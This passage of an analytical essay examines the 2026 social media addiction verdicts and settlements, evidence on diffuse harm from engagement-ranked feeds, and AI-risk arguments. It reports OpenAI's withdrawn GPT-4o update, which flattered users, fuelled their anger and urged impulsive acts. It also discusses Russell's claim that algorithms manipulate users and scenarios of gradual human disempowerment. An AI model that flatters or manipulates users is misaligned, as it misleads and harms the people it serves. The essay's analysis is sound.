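The companies' main legal objection is that nobody can separate the design from the content. They argue that endless scroll would not keep a child awake without interesting content, so the videos and photographs, for which Section 230 protects the platforms, must have helped hook K.G.M. The Race to the Bottom's *K.G.M. v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, a commentary on the case, predicts that Meta and Google will argue on appeal that her claim is really about how they recommend, organize and deliver other people's material.

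K.G.M.'s side can reply that the same videos would have been easier to stop watching if there had been a pause after each one. That is plausible, and a company could test it by giving some users autoplay and making playback stop after every video for others. But the objection still points to a difficulty for jurors, because if autoplay is hard to resist when the recommendations are good, they had to judge its effect while setting aside part of the reason it works.

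Causation is the other weak point. Gregory Dickinson, a law professor quoted in Bansal's *Social Media Addiction Cases Are Settling Before Trial. What Does It Mean?* (2026), says the companies have decent defences because a plaintiff will struggle to show that a specific feature caused her harm. Meta and Google could point to other troubles in K.G.M.'s life, but under the substantial-factor test these defeat her claim only if the platforms' part in her harm was trivial. Lawyers in later cases have argued over how much jurors should hear about such troubles. Law360's *Social Media Cos., Teens Spar Over Evidence Ahead Of Trials* describes a dispute about whether to tell them of alleged domestic violence in the teenagers' homes.

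The companies also argued to Kuhl that the First Amendment protects a publisher's right to carry lawful speech, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*. She rejected the argument, but an appeals court that accepts it could overturn the verdict without revisiting the evidence about K.G.M.'s health.

### New Mexico's different claim

A day before the Los Angeles verdict, a jury in New Mexico ordered Meta to pay $375 million. The jury found that Meta had broken state consumer protection law by misleading people about how safe its platforms were, Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026) reports. State investigators had posed as children on the platforms and recorded the sexual solicitations they received and Meta's response, according to San Mateo Daily Journal's *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable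 in landmark social media addiction trial*.

The state had to show that Meta's public statements did not match what Meta was offering, but it did not need to show that any feature had made a particular child depressed. Evidence that would be weak in a dispute about mental health, such as a memo in which an employee worries about a danger, can be strong in a deception case because it shows what the company knew when it reassured the public.

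In a second phase, a judge found that Meta had created a public nuisance, a legal wrong that harms a community at large. On 6 August he ordered the company to pay a further $567 million, most of it for treatment services for young people, according to the Associated Press's *Court orders Instagram and Facebook's Meta to pay $567M* (2026). The order also required new safety measures. Meta said it would appeal.

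### Settlements in place of verdicts

Four days later, a federal appeals court in San Francisco let more than 3,000 other lawsuits continue. It ruled that Meta and TikTok had appealed too early, because Section 230 is a defence against liability and not immunity from being sued, according to KSL's *US court rules Meta, other tech firms must face thousands of lawsuits*. The judges did not decide whether that defence covers claims about addictive design.

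The courts had chosen K.G.M.'s case and several others as bellwethers, test cases meant to show what the thousands of remaining cases are worth. No other bellwether had produced a verdict by early November 2026.

| Date in 2026 | Claimant | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| May | A Kentucky school district | Snap, YouTube, TikTok and then Meta settled |
| July | A teenager in Florida | Three companies settled, and the plaintiff dropped the case against Meta |
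| August | 47 states, with Washington DC and three territories | Meta agreed to pay up to $17.1 billion |
| August | Texas | Meta agreed to pay more than $1 billion |
| September | Alabama | TikTok agreed to pay at least $100 million |
| October and November | Two teenagers, from Mississippi and Illinois | All four companies settled before opening statements |

Eric Goldman, a law professor, told Bansal that bellwethers work as a kind of statistical sample, which is lost when the parties opt out. Dickinson thinks the companies are settling even cases they might win, because one hostile jury could award a huge sum. This is believable given the stakes. Claims Journal (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence put the theoretical liability to school districts alone at almost $400 billion. Because a company may settle to avoid that risk, a settlement is weak evidence of whether its product made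 anyone ill.

Meta's August agreement with the states ended a federal trial in Oakland in its second week. Meta admitted no wrongdoing, and the deal needed the judge's approval, according to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026). Teenagers would generally get two hours a day on Facebook and Instagram combined, and no access between midnight and 6am. About 30% of the money depends on YouTube and TikTok adopting similar measures and paying an equal sum between them, according to *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (Ortutay and Chan, 2026). Florida refused to join and plans to go to trial, according to Expert Institute, a company that supplies expert witnesses.

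One term does concern ranking. JURIST reports that Meta must offer teenagers the option of a feed that is not personalized, while Expert Institute says the algorithmic feed must become "non-default", which would go further. Few teenagers switched on Instagram's optional reminder to take a break, so this difference could determine whether the term has any effect.

### The European Commission and TikTok

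Under the European Union's Digital Services Act, regulators can act against very large platforms without identifying a user who was harmed. The law requires these platforms to assess the risks their services create, including risks to users' mental health, and to take reasonable steps to reduce them.

In February 2026 the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok had broken this law through addictive design, including infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and its highly personalized recommender system. The Commission said that TikTok had not properly assessed how these features might harm users, including children, and that its screen-time tools were too easy to dismiss. It suggested that TikTok phase out infinite scroll, introduce effective breaks and change its recommender system.

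Unlike the jurors in Los Angeles, the Commission could criticize the recommender directly. But it assessed the four features together, so its finding does not separate the risk of how the videos were chosen from the risk of playing them without a pause. TikTok rejected the finding and had the right to reply before any final decision, which could bring a fine of up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

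## Why there is no agreed failure event, and how firms and users responded

Knight Capital could see the cost of its faulty software in its own accounts, but nobody has a comparable figure for the harm from engagement-ranked feeds. Investigators and juries have blamed platforms for particular harms, in Myanmar and in the verdicts of 2026, though even in those cases people dispute what the ranking contributed. The broader claims about polarization and teenagers' mental health are not tied to a specific date or identifiable victims, either because the harm is too diffuse to see or because there is little of it.

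### Extra cases that nobody could identify

Suppose 10% of people score above the cut-off for depression, and a platform worsens everyone's score by 0.06 standard deviations (SD), the same size as the benefit Allcott and colleagues found when adults left Facebook. If scores follow a bell curve, the cut-off was 1.28 SD above the average and is now 1.22 SD above it, so the share of people over the cut-off rises to about 11.1%. In a population of 10 million, that is about 109,000 more people over the cut-off.

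None of the 109,000 people whom the platform pushed above the cut-off could show that it was responsible. They were already close to the cut-off, and their symptoms are like those of the million people who would have been above it anyway. For any one person above the cut-off, the chance that the platform made the difference is 109,000 ÷ 1,109,000, or about 10%. A court that asked whether each person would more likely than not have stayed below the cut-off without the platform would therefore reject every claim, including the 109,000 valid ones.

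The shift would also be hard to detect in health surveys. If it built up evenly over ten years, the share of depressed people would rise by 0.11 percentage points a year, which is less than the margin of error of about 0.6 points in a survey of 10,000 people. The full rise would be visible after a decade, but by then much else would have changed.

Experiments can detect small effects if they are large enough. In a simple trial with two equal groups, the number of people needed in each is roughly:

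n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d²

Here d is the effect in SD, 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance threshold, and 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting the effect. For an effect of 0.03 SD, about the size of the change in polarization that Stray and colleagues found, n is about 17,400 per group. Adjusting for participants' earlier answers reduces this to about 6,300 if the earlier and later answers correlate at 0.8.

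By the formula, a trial would need about 4,400 people per group to detect an effect of 0.06 SD. A trial that counted only how many people crossed the cut-off would need about 12,400 per group, because it would ignore every change that didn't move someone across it. Courts and health services mostly deal with cases, so they use the less sensitive measure.

### Obstacles that a larger sample does not remove

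The best public record of how Meta's feeds changed comes from a competition case, *Federal Trade Commission v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2025). The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), an American regulator, argued that Meta had bought Instagram and WhatsApp to protect a monopoly. Judge James Boasberg ruled for Meta on 18 November 2025, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Sullivan & Cromwell Discusses Meta Victory in FTC Case*.

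Boasberg's findings show why a comparison group is hard to find. Facebook has 240 million active users in the United States, and more than 170 million Americans used TikTok each month at the start of 2025. People who use neither are unusual, and they live among people who use at least one.

As the feeds changed, the share of Americans with a smartphone rose from 35% in 2011 to 91% in 2024, mobile data became fast and cheap enough for video, and friends moved their conversations into group chats. Any of these changes could explain a decline in mental health over those years. The feeds also kept changing. The share of Americans' time on Instagram spent on Reels, its short videos from strangers, more than tripled between early 2023 and early 2025. A study that followed Instagram users over those two years would have measured two rather different products.

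The company's own metrics may not show a problem either. Platforms rank by engagement because they get that feedback on every post, Narayanan explains in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, but they have no good way to measure the long-term effects of showing a particular post. If a feed becomes more moreish, in Kleinberg and colleagues' sense, engagement rises while the feed's value to users falls. The company's metrics then improve, whereas Knight Capital's software was losing the firm's own money.

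Narayanan also argues that many of the problems people blame on algorithms arise from algorithms and users together. Someone who thinks people on Twitter are too negative and someone who thinks its algorithm rewards negativity may be describing the same feedback loop. People who agree that a harm occurred can still disagree about whether the ranking caused it.

Stuart Russell describes another obstacle in *What is AI?* (2022), a filmed World Economic Forum interview. He says that people whom a feed has turned into extremists don't complain because they think their new beliefs are right and their old ones were wrong. This could explain why few people report having been radicalized. But a lack of complaints isn't evidence of manipulation, since people whom the feed has served well don't complain either.

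### Cutting political posts and restoring them

Companies changed their feeds while researchers still disagreed about the harms. Facebook began testing a feed with fewer political posts in February 2021. In early 2024, Instagram and Threads (Meta's rival to X) stopped recommending political posts from accounts a user did not follow, unless the user opted in. In January 2025, Meta announced that it would bring political posts back on all three platforms.

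Meta said it was responding to what users wanted both when it cut political posts and when it restored them. Users' wishes may have changed, but the reversal also came in January 2025, the month Donald Trump, who had long accused the company of censoring conservatives, returned to the presidency. Meta based neither decision on a finding about polarization, so the reversal is not evidence that the cuts had failed. Meta could have learned more by restoring political posts in some randomly chosen regions several months before others.

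### TikTok and the turn to recommended video

Competition changed the feeds more than criticism did. In 2018, Facebook updated its ranking to build the feed around friends and family. TikTok launched in the United States that same year and showed that people would spend hours watching strangers' videos chosen by an algorithm. Meta copied the format, adding Reels to Instagram in 2020 and to Facebook in 2021. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia found that by January 2025, Americans spent only 17% of their time on Facebook and 7% of their time on Instagram looking at friends' content.

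The FTC argued that Meta had neglected friends' posts even though users said in surveys that they wanted more of them. Boasberg rejected this because people were posting less in public and an internal Instagram presentation had concluded that the ranking was unlikely to be the reason friends' share of the feed was shrinking. Users' behaviour also differed from their survey answers. When Facebook showed some users 20% more of their friends' content and others 20% less, the time they spent on the site barely changed.

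Meta had also withheld Reels from a control group on Instagram. Compared with that group, people with Reels:

- spent 48% more time on the app
- opened it more than 10% more often
- were about 5% less likely to stop using it

Boasberg concluded that Meta was giving its customers what they wanted. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, a reflective self decides whether to open the app and an impulsive self prolongs the visit. If that is right, the second and third figures are better evidence than the first that people valued Reels. Most of the extra time came from longer visits. Each visit lasted up to about a third longer (1.48 / 1.10 ≈ 1.35), possibly because the videos were better or because they were harder to stop watching.

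The control group could also find similar videos on TikTok, so some of the gain may reflect where people watched short videos, not whether they were glad to be watching them. The experiment with friends' posts has a similar limit, because someone can value a feed more without spending longer on it. Boasberg had to decide whether Meta held a monopoly, and time spent is a reasonable measure of competition between apps. It is a weaker measure of whether an app leaves its users better off.

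### Whether users left or turned ranking off

Most users stayed, and more than three billion people use Facebook each month. Meta regularly asks people whether Facebook and Instagram care about their users and are good for the world. The scores have fallen over the years without a matching fall in use.

The FTC took this as a sign that unhappy users had nowhere else to go. Meta's head of survey research testified that the scores mostly follow news coverage and rose, for example, when Mark Zuckerberg announced that he would give away much of his wealth. Boasberg accepted that explanation and noted that users had plenty of alternatives and were taking them up "in droves". But the main alternatives were TikTok and YouTube, so people who moved there exchanged one engagement-ranked feed for another. Many of the students Bursztyn and colleagues studied disliked a platform but stayed on it because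 everyone else did, which is another possible explanation for why unhappy users stay.

Users have more clearly pulled back from posting in public. They now mostly share things by private message, often sending a friend a video that the algorithm recommended. Boasberg attributed this to changing social norms and the ease of group chats, and thought that people had also lost interest in friends' posts because their friend lists were full of acquaintances from years ago. It would be wrong to read the change as a protest against ranking.

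Few people seem to change their settings. In *Aligning Recommender Systems as Cause Area* (2019), Vendrov and Nixon say that almost nobody uses the controls for customizing a feed because it takes too much effort. They give no figures, but about two in a thousand teenagers used Instagram's optional break reminder, which fits their claim. Far more people may change a setting when doing so is easy. On X, where people could switch feeds with a tap, 24% of the participants in Gauthier and colleagues' experiment were already using the chronological feed, though people who volunteer for such a study may be unusual.

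Users protest when a change is sudden and visible. Narayanan notes that when Instagram moved towards recommended posts, an outcry forced it to undo some of the changes. It has since moved much further in that direction, but more gradually.

### An AI update withdrawn within days

In April 2025, OpenAI had the kind of agreed failure event that recommender feeds lack. Over 24 and 25 April, it released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic: it told people what they wanted to hear. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI's staff could see that something was wrong. They changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

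OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a cause that would be familiar to anyone who has worked on feeds. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI thinks this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Small-scale tests suggested that users liked the new model. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI trusted the test results and released it, a decision it later called wrong.

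| | Knight Capital, 2012 | GPT-4o update, 2025 | Engagement-ranked feeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time until the problem was clear | About 45 minutes | About three days | Still disputed after more than a decade |
| Where people could see it | The firm's losses | Individual answers | Averages over many users, if anywhere |
| The company's usual measures | Got worse | Looked good in tests | Often improved |

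A single conversation could reveal the flattery, and OpenAI's published rules for its models already discouraged it, so the company did not need to show that anyone had become ill. Feeds have no equivalent rule, because each post may be acceptable on its own and there is no agreed standard for what a particular person's feed should have contained that day. Willison (2025), a software developer's blog post, compares OpenAI's account to a good post-mortem of a service outage, which engineers can write when they know what changed and when.

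OpenAI also had a recent version of its model to go back to. Facebook could restore the ranking it used in 2015, but it could not bring back the friends who posted then. A Meta witness told Judge Boasberg that rivals would crush an app kept in its old form.

OpenAI withdrew the update quickly because the change was large. The company had made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year. If the same sycophancy had built up gradually over all five, each step might have looked like a small gain in user satisfaction, and nobody could have identified a particular weekend when the problem began.

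### How writers on AI risk use the case

Writers who worry about advanced AI often cite feeds as an early example of a system that optimized the wrong objective. Russell makes the strongest claims. In *Human Compatible*, he lists the resurgence of fascism among the consequences of algorithms that learned to change their users. He was more careful in the World Economic Forum interview. When asked whether algorithms were destroying society, he said we don't know because the companies keep the data to themselves. He still said that algorithms had learned to manipulate people, but added "at least according to the mathematical models that we've built".

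The simulation by Carroll, Russell and colleagues is one such model, and it is not evidence that real feeds have done this. Russell's argument for regulation doesn't depend on such evidence. He compares algorithms to medicines before governments regulated them, and regulators require trials of a new drug because nobody yet knows whether it is harmful.

The first half of *What failure looks like* (2019), by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano, could describe feeds, although the essay never mentions them. Christiano argues that trial and error is good at achieving goals people can measure quickly, such as persuading someone to vote for a candidate, but not at helping that person work out whom to vote for. He expects this gap to widen as AI improves. For a while people will notice the problems and patch the measures, but eventually the system will become too complex for them to correct.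 He writes that there "may not be any discrete point" at which everyone agrees that things have gone wrong.

Feeds resemble the early part of this story, because companies optimized a measurable proxy, patched it repeatedly, and left experts disagreeing about whether the result was bad. The resemblance ends before the later part, in which human reasoning can no longer compete with the systems people are trying to control. Facebook's staff traced much of their problem to particular terms in a formula and could change them. When they held back, they did so because the change would hurt the company.

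Vendrov and Nixon wanted people to work on recommender systems partly as practice for controlling more powerful AI. They also estimated the direct stakes. People were spending about 2.4 billion hours a day on Facebook, YouTube and Netflix, or 100 million person-years every year. If better recommendations would improve that time by 1%, the loss from current systems is equivalent to a million years of healthy life annually. The 1% is a guess, and Vendrov and Nixon say the total could be 100 times larger or smaller.

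Their opening paragraphs blamed recommender systems for damaged relationships, weaker thinking and political radicalization. In October 2021, after a reader challenged this, they added a note conceding that the evidence for concrete harms was "quite weak and speculative", but maintained that their main argument did not depend on it. This holds for the argument about practice, since researchers can learn from trying to make a feed follow users' wishes even if the old feed did no harm. The estimate of a million years depends more on the evidence, because it assumes that today's feeds fall short in ways that someone knows how to fix.

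In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that people could gradually lose control of their economies, cultures and governments without any AI seizing power. They think society serves people fairly well partly because it needs them as workers, taxpayers and audiences, and that AI could remove that need. They mention feeds only briefly, saying that recommendation algorithms have already made content more addictive and that society has "slowly and painfully" become aware of the dangers. They expect AI to create new dangers faster than people can develop such "cultural antibodies".

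Kulveit and colleagues assert the harms of recommender systems without weighing the evidence. They consider a system's dependence on people protective, and feeds still depend on people because a platform with no users has nothing to sell to advertisers. Recommender systems are more useful as evidence of how long a society takes to respond.

Jedlička (2026) objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that scenarios of this kind include feedback that makes matters worse but omit feedback that would slow this, such as protest, political conflict and organized resistance. That is somewhat unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who ask whether people would notice and coordinate, and give reasons why they might fail. But the history of feeds gives the objection some support, because parents, school districts, state governments and Australia's parliament all acted while researchers were still arguing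 about the harms.

Jedlička also stresses that people respond to what they think a technology does, which may differ from what it actually does. A bank can fail because its customers wrongly believe it is failing. Similarly, a public backlash against feeds does not show that feeds are harmful. The backlash may also target the wrong thing, since an age limit leaves the ranking unchanged for everyone old enough to have an account.

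### Diffuse harm, little harm or a conflict of interest

The lack of an agreed failure event is almost no evidence about whether the harm is diffuse or there is little harm, because such an event is unlikely in either case. Suppose someone considers the two equally probable, and puts the chance of seeing no agreed event at 95% if the harm is diffuse and 99% if there is little harm. Seeing no event should lower their probability of diffuse harm only from 50% to 49%. People claim too much when they cite the missing event as a sign of how insidious the harm is, or as proof that critics imagined it.

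Trials can help test whether the harm is real but diffuse, because small effects should persist as trials grow. The benefit of leaving Facebook did persist in a trial of almost 20,000 people, but that was an effect of the whole platform. There is less evidence that ranking causes diffuse harm, because moving people to a chronological feed did not detectably change how they felt about the political parties. People who believe it does can reply that the effect is even smaller, or appears only when everyone's feed changes, but they need to specify its size to keep the claim testable. For example, if ranking directly worsens well-being by 0.05 standard deviations, a trial with about 6,300 people in each group would probably detect it.

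The large 2020 trial of leaving Facebook found only about half the average benefit of earlier, smaller trials. Those who think there is little harm can cite this result, but the trial still found some benefit, and a small average effect is compatible with serious harm to a few people.

The third possibility is that the system kept people on the platform, as its engineers intended. Users never chose that objective, so any harm to them came from a conflict of interest with the company rather than a design error. This could explain why a company would leave a problem in place, whether the harm was large or small.

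One way to test for a conflict of interest is to look at what companies did after learning of a problem. If the problem hurts the company as well as its users, the company is likely to correct it without much prompting, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. If it hurts only users, a company with a conflict of interest is likely to leave it alone. Meta's refusal to turn on break reminders by default, reportedly to protect its core metrics, fits that prediction. So does Zuckerberg's reported unwillingness to reduce a boost for widely reshared posts if doing so meant a material loss of engagement.

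Other decisions fit less well. Facebook accepted a fall in time spent in 2018, although it also feared losing users in the long run. Reels earned less from advertising than the posts it replaced, at least at first, but Meta needed it to compete with TikTok. These decisions suggest that the conflict of interest is narrower than critics claim, and worst where users are harmed but do not leave. They do not rule it out, because a company that plans for the long term will sometimes give up revenue now to keep its users.

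Charging users directly might remove the conflict, but Meta's ad-free subscription in Europe does not test whether people would pay for a feed that served them better. It removes the advertisements without promising a different ranking. European regulators require Meta to offer the subscription, at €5.99 a month on the web or €7.99 in the apps, and fewer than one user in 10,000 has subscribed, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia.

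The explanation also affects which remedies would work. Better measurements should help if companies harm users because they can't measure what users want, but could make matters worse if the companies have a conflict of interest. Vendrov and Nixon warn that a system able to turn down the anger in a feed could also turn it up.
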